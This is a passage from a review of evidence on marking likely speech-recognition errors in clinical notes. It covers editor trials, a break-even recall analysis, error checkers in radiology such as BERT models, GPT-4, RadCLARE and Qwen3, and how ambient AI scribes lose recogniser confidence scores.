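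Better confidence scores might also help. Aggarwal and colleagues greatly improved Whisper's scores by retraining a copy of the model, but they tested them on recordings, not with editors. The null results apply to the marks people actually saw, many of which were on correct words.

These trials also counted every wrong word equally. A display that helped people catch a missing "no" but made them overlook two errors in "a" or "the" would have looked harmful. Testing whether marks reduce clinically significant errors would require many more notes. Zhou's transcriptionists left 41 such errors in 217 notes. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 250 notes with marks and 250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction by half, and more if the errors cluster in certain notes or with certain editors. A large transcription service could probably collect that many quickly.

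The table lists all six trials. "Not significant" means that the difference could easily be chance.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Word error rate before correction | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suhm and Myers | 15 students and university staff | Dictate newspaper sentences and correct them by speech and pen | About 25% | Highlights and a jump button, or neither | 4.1 words corrected per minute with marks, 4.8 without; not significant |
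| Endo and colleagues | Not stated in the abstract | Correct every error in text with simulated errors | 10% to 19% | Highlights and a jump command, or neither | 13% faster with marks; significance not reported |
| Vertanen and Kristensson | 16 volunteers at a university | Dictate news passages and click on errors, which the program then fixed | 8.5% | Red underlining or none | 84% of errors found with marks, 81% without; 9.7 seconds against 9.0; neither significant |
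| Sperber and colleagues | 9 transcribers, students and online workers | Correct low-confidence segments of TED talks, with replay | 17.6% | Editing with or without shaded words | 13.4% of words wrong afterwards with marks, 13.1% without; not significant; negligible effect on speed |
| Kuhn and colleagues | 36 students and researchers | Correct German transcripts live, without replay | 5.5% to 6.3% | No marks, sparse marks or dense marks | 47%, 48% and 45% of errors removed; not significant |
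| Nowrin and Vertanen | 48 online workers | Listen to a short phrase and say whether it contains an error | 15% | Slow playback for doubtful phrases, or three alternatives | 85% correct, against 76% when always slow (significant) and 80% at normal speed (not significant) |

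## What marking does to the errors it misses

Marks made little difference to how many errors people found in total, but they can still change which errors people find. In the dictation trial by Vertanen and Kristensson, people found more of the errors that the program had marked and probably fewer of those it had not. If people miss an unmarked error such as a missing "no", marking could make a note more dangerous even if it reduces the number of errors.

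### A trial of detection alone

Vertanen and Kristensson wanted to measure how well people find errors, separately from how long they take to fix them. Their 16 participants read out 20 passages with marks and 20 without, each about 20 words long. The recogniser's word error rate was 8.5%, close to the 7.9% they had measured for beginners using the commercial program Dragon.

The original passage disappeared before the recogniser's text came up, so participants had to rely on memory and on whether the text made sense, much like a doctor correcting a dictation. They clicked on anything that looked wrong. The program had the correct text, so it fixed real errors at once and recorded a false click if the word was already right.

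In the marked version, the program underlined words in red. The line was strongest at a confidence score of 0 and faded to white at 1, so above 0.9 it was almost invisible. Where a word might be missing, the program left an underlined gap, which was wider at more doubtful spots.

After finding no clear overall benefit, the researchers split the errors into two groups at a confidence score of 0.9. They could do this for the versions with and without marks because the recogniser had scored every word in both.

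| Share of errors found | Without marks | With marks | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 81% | 84% | 0.388 |
| Score of 0.9 or below (visible underline) | 81% | 92% | 0.001 |
| Score above 0.9 (no visible underline) | 82% | 71% | 0.085 |

The gain on marked errors is solid. Participants made slightly fewer false clicks with marks than without (0.20 per passage against 0.27), so clicking on everything red does not explain the gain.

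The loss on unmarked errors is much less certain. Judging by the reported test, the true effect could range from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about two. Each participant had only about 34 errors to find in each version, and perhaps 13 of them had no visible mark, so missing one of these changed that person's rate by nearly eight points.

Participants also seem to have differed in how they used the marks. In Vertanen's data, the standard deviation between participants for unmarked errors was 11 points without marks and 20 with them. Each participant had so few of these errors that chance alone would produce about 11 points without marks and 13 with them. One participant wrote that the underlining "drew attention to subtle errors", while another reported ignoring it. The average loss of 11 points may therefore reflect a large loss for some participants and none for others.

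### The break-even point

Marking helps overall only if the extra marked errors people find outnumber the extra unmarked errors they miss. Let R be recall, the share of errors that the program marks. Suppose that marking raises detection of marked errors by g percentage points and lowers detection of unmarked ones by l points. Then:

change in overall detection = R × g − (1 − R) × l

This is positive when R × g is greater than (1 − R) × l. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

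marking helps only if R > l ÷ (g + l)

In this trial, g was 92 − 81 = 11 and l was 82 − 71 = 11, so the break-even recall is 11 ÷ 22, or one half. A program that marked fewer than half of the errors would leave people worse off than if they had plain text.

The paper does not state the recall, but the detection rates imply it. With marks, people found 92% of the marked errors, 71% of the unmarked ones and 84% of all errors:

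84 = 92 × R + 71 × (1 − R), so R = 13 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.62

This agrees with the estimate of about 60% from the paper's other error rates. Vertanen also writes that the program failed to underline 3% of "erroneous words", which would mean a recall of 0.97. That can't be right, because people would then have found about 91% of all errors. The 3% is more likely a share of all words.

At a recall of 0.62, the formula gives an improvement of 2.6 points, far too small for a trial with 16 people to detect. Vertanen concluded that marking seemed to be at "a break-even point". The loss is too uncertain to allow a more precise conclusion. If the true loss were zero, marks would help at any recall, but if it were 24 points, they would help only at a recall above 0.69, and the marks in this trial would have done net harm.

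### How current recognisers compare

The nine recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested had recalls between 0.36 and 0.64. If marking raises detection of the errors it flags by 11 points and lowers detection of those it misses by 11 points, overall detection would rise by about three points with the best recogniser and fall by about three with the worst. Recall was above 0.5 for five of the nine, exactly 0.5 for two and below 0.5 for two.

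Those recall figures exclude missing words. If missing words made up 35% of errors, as in Zhou's drafts, even the recogniser with the best recall would mark only about 42% of all errors, and marking would lower detection by about two points. The 0.62 from Vertanen's trial already includes missing words, but participants found 73% of them both with and without marks.

A developer could raise recall by setting a higher threshold, but the gain might shrink, since dense marks were less effective at directing Kuhn's participants to errors. The formula has no separate term for false alarms. Their effect must be included in g and l, so both would need to be measured again at each new threshold.

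The loss can also depend on recall. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked 163 people to look for a rotated T among rotated Ls on a noisy background. One group saw no marks. For the other two, whenever a T was present, a red circle surrounded either the T or one of the Ls. The circle surrounded the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other.

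| | No marks | Circle on T 75% of the time | Circle on T 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Ts found | – | 89% | 84% |
| Unmarked Ts found | – | 42% | 62% |
| All Ts found | 63% | 78% | 67% |

Detection of unmarked targets fell by 21 percentage points with the reliable circles and by one point, which could easily be chance, with the unreliable ones. The break-even recall was therefore about 0.45 for the reliable circles and 0.05 for the unreliable ones. If detection had also fallen by 21 points with the unreliable circles, people using them would have found about 53% of the targets instead of 67%.

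This is a good reason not to apply the figure of one half mechanically to a recogniser with a recall of 0.36. Editors who know that its marks miss most errors may go on reading everything, but they first have to learn this. Moher's participants practised on 50 displays and were told after each one whether they had been right. A doctor who signs a note containing an unmarked error usually gets no such feedback.

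### When errors differ in harm

The break-even formula counts a missing "no" and a wrong "the" as one error each. To allow for harm, give every error a weight and replace R with the marked errors' share of the total weight:

marking reduces expected harm only if (weight of marked errors ÷ weight of all errors) > l ÷ (g + l)

Suppose a draft has five errors. Four are trivial, such as "a" for "the", and the program marks all of them. The fifth is a missing "no" in "no signs of cancer", which the program can't mark. The weights, which are invented, are 1 for each trivial error and 10 for the missing "no". The chances of overlooking each error come from Vertanen and Kristensson's trial.

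| | Weight | Missed without marks | Missed with marks | Expected harm without marks | Expected harm with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four marked trivial errors | 1 each | 19% | 8% | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| One unmarked missing "no" | 10 | 18% | 29% | 1.80 | 2.90 |
| Total | 14 | | | 2.56 | 3.22 |

On average, the editor finds 4.39 of the five errors with marks and 4.06 without, so detection rises from 81% to 88%, but expected harm also rises by about a quarter. The program marks 80% of the errors, and these carry only 4 ÷ 14, or 29%, of the weight. At these rates, marking does more harm than good if the missing "no" matters more than four trivial errors combined.

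The result would reverse if the program marked a wrong drug name (weight 10) and missed four trivial errors. Marking would then reduce expected harm, even with a recall of only 20%. A hospital would therefore need to know whether clinically significant errors tend to get low confidence scores, as well as how many errors the program marks.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 professional translators edited machine translations containing 13 serious planted errors, with one of three kinds of highlighting or with none. The translators fixed 44% of the planted errors without highlights and 60% to 63% with them. In one medical abstract, the researchers had changed "no significant differences" to "significant differences". Three of the six translators without highlights restored the negation, compared with two, two and three of six in the highlighted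 groups. Two of the three kinds of highlighting had marked this error in both target languages. Six people per group are too few to show that highlights fail on negations, but the case shows how highlights can raise the overall correction rate without helping translators fix an important error.

### Why people might miss more unmarked errors

Vertanen and Kristensson suspected that people saw the red lines, assumed the rest was fine and stopped checking it. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a way to score uncertainty in text written by language models, similarly warns that readers may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked.

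Limited time could produce the same pattern even if readers didn't trust the marking. A person who spends a few seconds on each red word has less time for the others. Participants in the dictation trial had no deadline, but they were told to work quickly as well as accurately. They took about as long with marks as without, which is consistent with their shifting attention from unmarked words to marked ones.

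Without marks, people found high-scoring errors about as often as low-scoring ones (82% and 81%). Unmarked errors may still be harder to see because high-scoring words often fit their sentences, but that can't be the whole explanation. A red line could also draw the eye away from the plain text around it. The difference could also be due to chance, because each participant dictated different passages in the two versions and so met different errors.

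An experiment on electronic prescribing supports trust in the software, rather than limited time, as the reason people miss unmarked errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe for fictional patients, each with one dangerous order on the list. The students missed 49% of these orders when the software had no alerts and 8% when it correctly warned them. When it failed to warn them, they missed 78%, even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

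Interrupting the students or giving them more complex cases did not change the result, though it might have if they had been short of time or attention. However, whenever the software missed the dangerous order, it also raised a false alarm about a safe one, and this distraction may have caused part of the 29-point loss. The students did have clinical training, but they were choosing drugs rather than proofreading.

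Warnings can reduce the loss, but apparently only if they are blunt. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained students to look for cancers in mammograms on which red boxes marked suspicious areas. A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer had no effect. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. That group missed fewer cancers outside the boxes than a group told to use them, and did not miss more cancers inside the boxes.

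The evidence for that improvement was weak (p = 0.04), and the improvement did not recur when only one image in ten contained a cancer, a rate closer to that of real screening. Participants had ten seconds to answer but took less than two on average, so the time limit probably did not cause their misses.

Highlighting also doesn't always reduce checking of the unhighlighted text. In the study by Sarti and colleagues, Dutch translators working on medical texts with highlights changed 5% to 7% of the unhighlighted text, while those working without highlights changed 8% to 9% of the same passages. Italian translators changed more with highlights (5% to 11%) than without (2%). These figures measure edits, many of which may have been matters of taste, so they don't show how many errors either group missed.

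### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, researchers could give every editor the same drafts with known errors. Each error would appear on a marked page for some editors and an unmarked page for others, so differences in difficulty between errors would cancel out. The researchers would also vary whether editors learn beforehand that the marks miss about half of the errors, and whether they have a time limit.

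| Cause of the loss | Effect of the warning | Effect of removing the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the marks | Loss shrinks | Loss remains |
| Limited time | Loss remains | Loss shrinks |
| Red lines make plain text less noticeable | Loss remains | Loss remains, mostly close to marks |

The causes could also combine, in which case both changes would help a little. Tracking editors' eyes, or logging which parts of the recording they replay, would show whether they skip unmarked sentences or read them and miss the error. Another version could show the marks only after the editor has read the draft once. Kunar and Watson cite earlier work in which people missed fewer cancers when the boxes appeared after a first look instead of immediately.

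Such an experiment could be small. At the detection rates in Vertanen and Kristensson's trial, an 80% chance of showing that a warning removes the whole loss would require about 420 opportunities to catch an unmarked error in each of four groups (with and without marks, with and without the warning). Each group would need to edit about 17 drafts if each draft had 25 unmarked errors, as in the earlier example based on Zhou's notes, or about 60 if a modern recogniser left about seven per draft. Both numbers would rise if some editors trusted the marks much more than others. Showing that a warning removes only half of the loss would take about four times as many drafts.

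## Programs that check the finished text for likely errors

Marks based on a recogniser's own scores catch about half of the visible errors and hardly any missing words. An error checker is a separate program that checks the finished text for likely errors. It can flag a word even if the recogniser scored it at 0.99, and some checkers can also mark where a word seems to be missing. Most of the research comes from radiology, where reports are short, numerous and similar.

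### Words that seldom appear together

Voll, Atkins and Forster (2007), in *Improving the Utility of Speech Recognition Through Error Detection*, relied on word co-occurrence, which is how often words appear near each other in past reports. In its simplest form, the statistic is:

probability of a word, given a neighbour = times the two appear close together ÷ times the neighbour appears

In an invented example, "dilated" appears 1,000 times in a hospital's old reports, with "mildly" nearby 300 times, "markedly" 100 times and "miles" never. If the recogniser turns "mildly dilated" into "miles dilated", the checker flags "miles" because its probability is 0. But if the recogniser turns "markedly dilated" into "mildly dilated", the wrong word has a probability of 0.30 and the right one 0.10, so the error appears more normal than what the radiologist said.

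The abstract reports a detection rate as high as "96% in some cases" but no false alarm rate. The 96% means little on its own, because a checker that flagged every word would find all the errors. Two checkers could both find 96% of the errors and still differ widely in how many correct words they flag. In a 200-word report with six errors, a checker that flagged 5% of the correct words would raise about ten false alarms, and one that flagged 30% would raise about 58.

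Later checkers drew on more than one kind of evidence. *A Hybrid Approach to Improving Automatic Speech Recognition Via NLP* (Voll, 2007) combined several tests and reported gains of 22% in recall and 6% in precision. The Brigham and Women's Hospital (2019) project behind the study of 217 notes also tried a neural network and a topic model, which judges whether a word suits the document's subject. The neural network had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 77%, and the topic model had 24%.

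### Learning from clinicians' edits

*Automatically Detecting Likely Edits in Clinical Notes Created Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen, 2017) describes a program trained to predict which parts of a draft a clinician would change. The program found 67% of the edited sentences and 45% of the edited words at a false detection rate of 15%.

If that rate is the share of unedited words that the program flagged, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags. In a 500-word note where the clinician changed 20 words, the program would flag nine of those and 72 words that the clinician left unchanged. Flagging whole sentences would probably be more practical.

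Clinicians' edits are also imperfect training data. Some only rephrase the text, and any error the clinician overlooked is counted as correct. A program trained on them could learn to ignore the errors that clinicians tend to miss.

### A language model trained on invented errors

Few hospitals had such a tool at the time. In 2020, *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* described error detection in radiology as still depending entirely on proofreading.

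In *Application of a Domain-specific BERT for Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Chaudhari, Liu and Chen (2022) started from BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. To produce enough training examples, they used a program to corrupt sentences from 114,008 radiology reports. It dropped words, added words, or replaced words with similar-sounding ones, at the 7.4% error rate that Zhou and colleagues had found in unedited drafts.

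The model learned to label each word as normal, inserted, substituted or preceded by a gap, so it could mark a missing word by flagging the one after it. On new reports with generated errors, it still caught only 52% of missing words, compared with 75% of substitutions and 95% of insertions.

The team ran three tests, with these results for whole sentences:

| Test | Sentences with an error | Share found | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
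|---|---|---|---|
| Generated errors | 27,251 | 89% | 8% |
| Signed reports | 34 | 82% | 12% |
| Errors noticed during dictation | 92 | 75% | Not measured |

The first two tests differed mainly in their rate of false alarms. In the test on generated errors, 94% of the flagged sentences contained an error. In signed reports, only 13% did, so a radiologist would have to check seven or eight flagged sentences to find one error.

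Most of this gap exists because errors are rare in signed reports. About 2% of sentences in the signed reports had an error, compared with more than half in the generated set. Even if the model had worked equally well on both sets, its precision on the signed reports would have been only about 19%.

The third test was closest to the intended use. Over 28 days, four radiologists saved each faulty sentence as it appeared on the screen, before correcting it. They saved no correct sentences, so the test can't measure false alarms, and it leaves out any errors they failed to notice. Ten of the 92 faulty sentences were grammatically and medically correct, so nobody could have recognised them as errors without the scan or the rest of the report.

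A second model suggested corrections. Its first suggestion was right for 46% of a sample of generated errors, and one of its top three was right for 56%.

### Comparing the text with the sound

A checker that uses the recording can, in principle, catch a sentence that makes sense but that the speaker never said. Meripo and Konam built one at the medical documentation company Abridge and described it in *ASR Error Detection via Audio-Transcript entailment* (2022). One neural network processes a stretch of audio, another processes the corresponding text, and a third component predicts whether the audio and text agree.

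The program was trained and tested on 3,807 doctor-patient conversations, which Google's recogniser had transcribed with a word error rate of 41%. In one example, the recogniser transcribed "Probably you won't give a timetable" as "Probably you want to give a timetable". For comparison, a second version of the program used the recogniser's confidence scores instead of the audio.

The audio version misjudged 26.2% of the segments and the confidence version 29.8%. For errors in medical terms, the figures were 23.0% and 27.2%. Audio therefore provided information that confidence scores did not, but the gain was only about four percentage points. The checker judges whole segments of up to 30 seconds, so an editor would still have to find the wrong word. Meripo and Konam did not report separately how well it caught fluent errors, where audio ought to help most.

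### General-purpose language models

Researchers can now instruct a general-purpose language model to look for errors in a report, without training a model for the task. Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Large Language Models for Detection of Speech Recognition Errors in Radiology Reports*, did this with 3,233 CT and MRI reports. According to the figures that Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025) quote in *RadCLARE*, GPT-4 found all the clinically significant errors, with a precision of 76.9%. For other errors, its recall was 94.7% and its precision 93.9%. Radiologists had identified the errors by reading the reports, so a recall of 100% does not rule out errors that both they and GPT-4 missed.

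Other researchers inserted errors deliberately, so they knew where the errors were. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a test by Gertz and colleagues of 200 reports in which GPT-4 found 82.7% of the inserted errors and senior radiologists found 89.3%. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, put 397 errors into 100 reports. GPT-4o found 88%, and two open models that a hospital could run on its own computers found 79% and 73%.

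The four models in Salam's study raised only one false alarm in 80 checks of error-free reports, but those checks covered just 20 reports, each checked by all four models. The faulty reports had about two errors per 100 words, nearly seven times the rate in the signed notes that Zhou's team examined. Real signed reports contain far fewer errors, so a checker has far more correct text that it could wrongly flag for each error it could find.

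Three teams tested the same checker on both kinds of error:

| Checker | Inserted or simulated errors found | Natural errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhari and colleagues, BERT | 89% | 82% in signed reports, 75% during dictation |
| Meripo and Konam, audio and text | 81% | 72% |
| Zhou, Wei and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 89% and 83% in two samples |

The last row comes from *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that traced the 217 notes. Its inserted errors were in English reports and its natural ones in Chinese reports, so language may explain part of the difference. Still, all three checkers did worse on natural errors, by 5 to 14 percentage points, so results on inserted errors are best read as optimistic estimates.

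### RadCLARE in daily use

Union Hospital in Wuhan has made the most extensive routine use of a checker. It added RadCLARE to its radiology reporting system in June 2023, and Pan and colleagues compared finalised reports from before and after the change.

RadCLARE combines a BERT model with a set of rules. The model predicts each word from the words around it. If a report contains "left lung business", it can suggest "left lung upper lobe", since the two phrases sound alike in Chinese. The rules flag combinations that can't be right, such as a prostate in a report on a woman. The check starts when the radiologist submits the report, and it takes a few seconds. If the program finds a likely error, a pop-up window shows it with a suggested correction, and the radiologist decides what to do.

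| | July 2022 to June 2023 | July 2023 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finalised reports | 571,264 | 873,030 |
| Reports with an error | 23,909 (4.19%) | 7,408 (0.85%) |
| Spelling errors per 10,000 reports | 413 | 87 |
| Confusions of side per 10,000 reports | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Wrong imaging method per 10,000 reports | 18 | 9 |

The overall error rate fell by 80%. At the old rate, the second period would have had about 29,000 more faulty reports. Nearly 90% of the errors in the first period were spelling errors, which in Chinese include wrong characters that sound like the right ones. Left-right confusions, which are rarer but more dangerous, fell by about 60%. Pan and colleagues do not separate dictated reports from typed ones, so these results are not specific to speech recognition.

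This was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, with no group of radiologists working without the checker. Changes in staff, templates or other software could have contributed to the fall. A change in the mix of work is an unlikely explanation, because the fall occurred in X-ray, CT and MRI reports, by day and by night, and among both junior and senior radiologists. Pan and colleagues also adjusted the monthly rates for the number and type of reports, but not for any existing trend.

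The way the errors were counted is a bigger problem. The team says it lacked the staff to review all the reports by hand, so RadCLARE presumably did most of the counting. If so, the count includes only the kinds of errors that RadCLARE can recognise, which are the same kinds it was prompting radiologists to fix.

Two experienced radiologists checked 1,000 reports from the first period by hand. RadCLARE found 437 of the 506 errors they identified, or 86%, and wrongly flagged 58 reports. If it also missed 14% of the errors in the full count, and those missed errors stayed as common as before, the true fall would be nearer 70% than 80%. False alarms would have the opposite effect, because a report that the radiologist rightly left unchanged would still count as faulty.

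The hand-checked sample doesn't fit the main result, however. The paper describes the 1,000 reports as randomly selected, but at a rate of 4.19%, only about 42 of them should have contained errors. RadCLARE's misses can't explain the discrepancy, since it found most of the 506. The paper gives no explanation, but the sample may have been chosen to include many faulty reports, or the two counts may have used different definitions.

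Radiologists may also have become more careful. Several told the researchers that the alerts had made them more aware of such errors. That would be a benefit of the program, but it might fade, and simple feedback on past reports might provide some of the same benefit.

RadCLARE very likely reduced the errors it can recognise, but the 80% figure is much less certain. A stronger test would run the checker on every report and show its alerts to a randomly chosen half of the radiologists. People who don't know which radiologists saw the alerts would then check a sample of reports from both groups. Pan and colleagues say they plan randomised trials.

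### False alarms at scale

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published detection rate on natural errors. The researchers compared five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 10,000 reports from a hospital in Kunming. They then ran the best performer, Alibaba's open model Qwen3, on all 95,582 reports. Two senior radiologists had found errors in 4.6% of these, although a senior colleague had already reviewed each report as part of routine work.

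Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were right. That is roughly 4,900 flagged reports, about 490 of which had no error. According to the paper, senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day. At that pace, a radiologist would see about five flagged reports a day and a false alarm every other day. Marks based on confidence scores produce far more false alarms. In the earlier worked example, they fell on 13 correct words in a single note.

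The model was less reliable when it had to compare different parts of a report. Of the contradictions it flagged between the findings and the conclusion, 75% were real. On 44,839 reports from a second hospital, its average accuracy across the error categories was 94%, down from 98%.

The 99% is surprisingly high, because the two radiologists had a positive agreement of only 79% on which reports contained errors before they settled their differences. Wang and colleagues say the radiologists did not see the models' output, so copying does not explain the 99%.

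Zhou, Wei and colleagues used 1,551 errors from the correction records of a hospital in Wenzhou. In the smaller of their two samples, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors, compared with 80% for junior radiologists and 78% for senior ones. It wrongly flagged 3% of the error-free reports. At that rate, if 4.6% of reports contained errors, as in Kunming, more than two in five flags would be false.

There are two reasons to treat the detection rates with caution. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the models that helped find candidate errors for the answer key, which could have favoured it, although a senior radiologist made the final decisions. The errors also came from records of changes that someone had already made, so errors that everyone missed were probably under-represented.

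Commercial products can be much less precise than either model. The 2026 review describes a study by Kathait and colleagues of a commercial program that checks for left-right confusion. Of the 898 reports it flagged, 64% were false alarms. A newer prototype that used a language model classified 97.4% of cases correctly from the text, and 98.3% when it also had access to the images.

### Whether radiologists act on the flags

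None of these studies reports how often clinicians accepted a flag. Only RadCLARE's alerts reached radiologists during normal work, and Pan and colleagues don't say how many alerts there were, how many led to a change or how many the radiologists dismissed. In a survey, 44 of the 46 radiologists were satisfied with the program and 43 said it made them more productive. Satisfaction is a poor measure of how often they accepted alerts, since people can like a checker and still dismiss many of its alerts.

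In the Wenzhou study, a radiologist reviewed the corrections that DeepSeek-R1 proposed and considered 95% of them accurate. Some of the rejected corrections conflicted with professional terms or a radiologist's writing habits. The 95% figure is the closest available to an acceptance rate, but the review took place outside normal work. A busy radiologist might accept fewer corrections, or accept a wrong one without much thought.

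A hospital could easily collect the missing figures by having the reporting system record each alert and whether the radiologist accepted it, changed the text in some other way or dismissed it. Regularly reviewing a sample of these records would show whether radiologists were dismissing correct alerts or accepting wrong ones.

Speed matters too, because an alert that arrives after the radiologist has opened the next scan is easy to ignore. On the larger Wenzhou sample, DeepSeek-R1 took about 49 seconds per report and found 89% of errors, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about eight seconds and found 85%. Qwen3 took about six seconds per report in the Kunming study.

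### Fluent sentences that nobody said

A program that checks only the text can't determine whether a plausible sentence matches what the doctor said. Chaudhari and colleagues write that "left" in place of "right" (or the reverse) and an added or missing "no" are generally impossible to detect from a single sentence. Checking the whole report can catch some of these errors, but only if another passage contradicts them.

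The large studies of natural errors mostly leave out those that read as correct text. The reviewers in Kunming had only the text, and the Wenzhou team excluded reports with errors that could be confirmed only by looking at the scan. The recall figures of 83% and 99% therefore count only errors that a careful reader could find in the text. Both are far above the break-even recall of one half estimated from the dictation trial, but recall among all errors would be lower. If 11% of errors read as correct text, as in Chaudhari's third test, a checker that found 83% of the rest would find about 74% overall. The true share that read as correct text is probably higher than 11%, because the radiologists in that test saved only the errors they noticed.

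Different sources of information reveal different errors:

| Error | Recogniser's confidence score | Text of the whole report | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8 electricians" for "atelectasis" | Reveals it if the score is low | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| "Left" for "right" in the conclusion | Reveals it if the score is low | Reveals it if the findings give the correct side | Reveals it |
| "PRN" missing from an oxycodone order | No word to score | Reveals it only if another passage says "as needed" | Reveals it |
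| Doctor says "50 mg" but means 5 mg | Doesn't reveal it | Reveals it if the dose is implausible or contradicted | Doesn't reveal it |

The last row is where text checkers have a clear advantage, since they can query a doctor's own mistake as transcriptionists used to.

The scan can also help show whether a flagged report contains an error. In Kathait's study, adding images raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, equivalent to about eight of the 898 flagged reports. The gain may be larger for reports that the text-based program did not flag, because these include reports whose mistakes are not apparent from the text.

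The American College of Radiology has published Kim's specification, *Virtual Transcriptionist Dictation Assistant*, for a program that would take the finished report and the radiologist's voice recording as inputs. It would look for recognition errors, the wrong age, sex or side of the body, and contradictions between the findings and the conclusion. If it worked as intended, it could catch both the missing "PRN" and the wrong dose. The hospital would have to keep each recording at least until the check was complete.

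## What changes when a language model writes the note

A dictated note should contain the words the doctor spoke, while an ambient scribe's note or a chart summary should contain only the important parts of its source, reworded. Confidence highlighting depends on four conditions that dictation mostly meets and generated text mostly doesn't.

| Condition | Dictation | Ambient-scribe note | Chart summary |
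|---|---|---|---|
| The error is a word on the page | Usually | Less often, because most errors are omissions | Less often, for the same reason |
| The score measures agreement with the source | Yes, imperfectly | No, the recogniser's score stops at the transcript | No, there is no recogniser's score |
| The reader can check a marked item quickly | Yes, if the recording still exists | Sometimes, through links to the transcript | Only with links to the chart |
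| The reader knows what the text should say | Mostly | Partly | Often not |

In Zhou's drafts, about two-thirds of the errors were wrong or added words, which a program can colour. The most common error in generated text is the omission of something important, which leaves no words to colour. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) counted 127 errors in drafts by two commercial scribes, and 88 were omissions. Fewer than a third of the errors therefore had any text to mark. In the chart summaries that Kahl's ten doctors tried, about one in ten errors (5 of 51) did.

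The recogniser scores the words of the transcript. The note is a different text, so those scores don't carry over to it automatically. The language model has its own probability for each token, which measures how predictable the token is from the input and the text so far. A low probability often means only that several wordings are acceptable. If "Continue", "Remains on" and "Taking" are equally good ways to begin a sentence, each might get a probability of about a third. A chart summary is written from existing text, with no recogniser scores, so this probability is the only built-in score.

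To check a marked word in a dictated note, an editor plays a second or two of audio. Some AI scribes offer links to the transcript instead. Amazon Web Services says its HealthScribe service links every sentence in its summaries to the consultation transcript. But the transcript may be wrong, and the recording may no longer exist. O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion of recordings and transcripts as preferable where appropriate. The patient's chart stays available, but it is long. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, which contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission. Without a link, checking one statement in a note could mean searching every sentence from that admission.

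In dictation, the correct transcript is what the doctor said, and a transcriptionist can check it by listening. A doctor who reviews an ambient note was at the visit but has no single correct note to compare it with. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which only 35.8% of statements were consistent across different scribes' notes on the same encounter. People often read a chart summary because they haven't read the chart, so they can judge whether a statement is plausible but not whether it is true of this patient.

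### One misheard drug name

This example is illustrative, and the scores are invented. A doctor tells a kidney transplant patient, "Stay on the Rapamune, 4 mg a day." Rapamune helps prevent the body from rejecting the kidney. The recogniser transcribes "Rapamune" as "verapamil", a drug for high blood pressure and heart problems.

1. The recogniser writes "Stay on the verapamil, 4 mg a day". It gives "verapamil" a score of 0.45 and every other word a score above 0.90.
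2. The scribe sends the text to a language model without the scores.
3. The model writes "Continue verapamil 4 mg daily".
4. The doctor reads a tidy sentence with no sign that the drug name was doubtful.

In dictation, a program with a threshold of 0.60 would have marked the word after the first step.

The language model's own probability doesn't replace the lost score. The transcript names one drug at this point, so after writing "Continue", the model might give "verapamil" a probability of 0.98. The number is high because the model is copying its input faithfully. The chance that the note names the right drug is a different quantity:

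chance the note is right = (chance the transcript is right × chance the model copies it) + (chance the transcript is wrong × chance the model corrects it)

If the recogniser's score is well calibrated and the model corrects a wrong name 2% of the time, the chance that the drug is right is 0.45 × 0.98 + 0.55 × 0.02, or about 0.45. A program that displayed 0.98 would show more than twice that chance.

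A model with more information could do better. Verapamil tablets usually contain tens or hundreds of milligrams, so 4 mg is suspicious, and the patient's medication list should include Rapamune. But most ambient tools do not directly access the patient's chart, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

Confusions like this reach real orders. ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* describes a pharmacist who received an order for procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, for a patient with no documented history of cancer. The prescriber had wanted prochlorperazine, which treats nausea. They had used speech recognition and then picked the wrong drug from a list, so it is unclear whether the recogniser got the name wrong.

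Some direct evidence also suggests that AI scribes copy faulty input. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test of two scribes in simulated visits where an interpreter made 20 errors, ten when interpreting the patient and ten when interpreting the clinician. One scribe carried 11 errors into the note, eight from interpreting the patient and three from interpreting the clinician. The other carried 12, ten from interpreting the patient and two from interpreting the clinician. The scribes may have repeated fewer of the clinician errors because they could use the clinician's original words.

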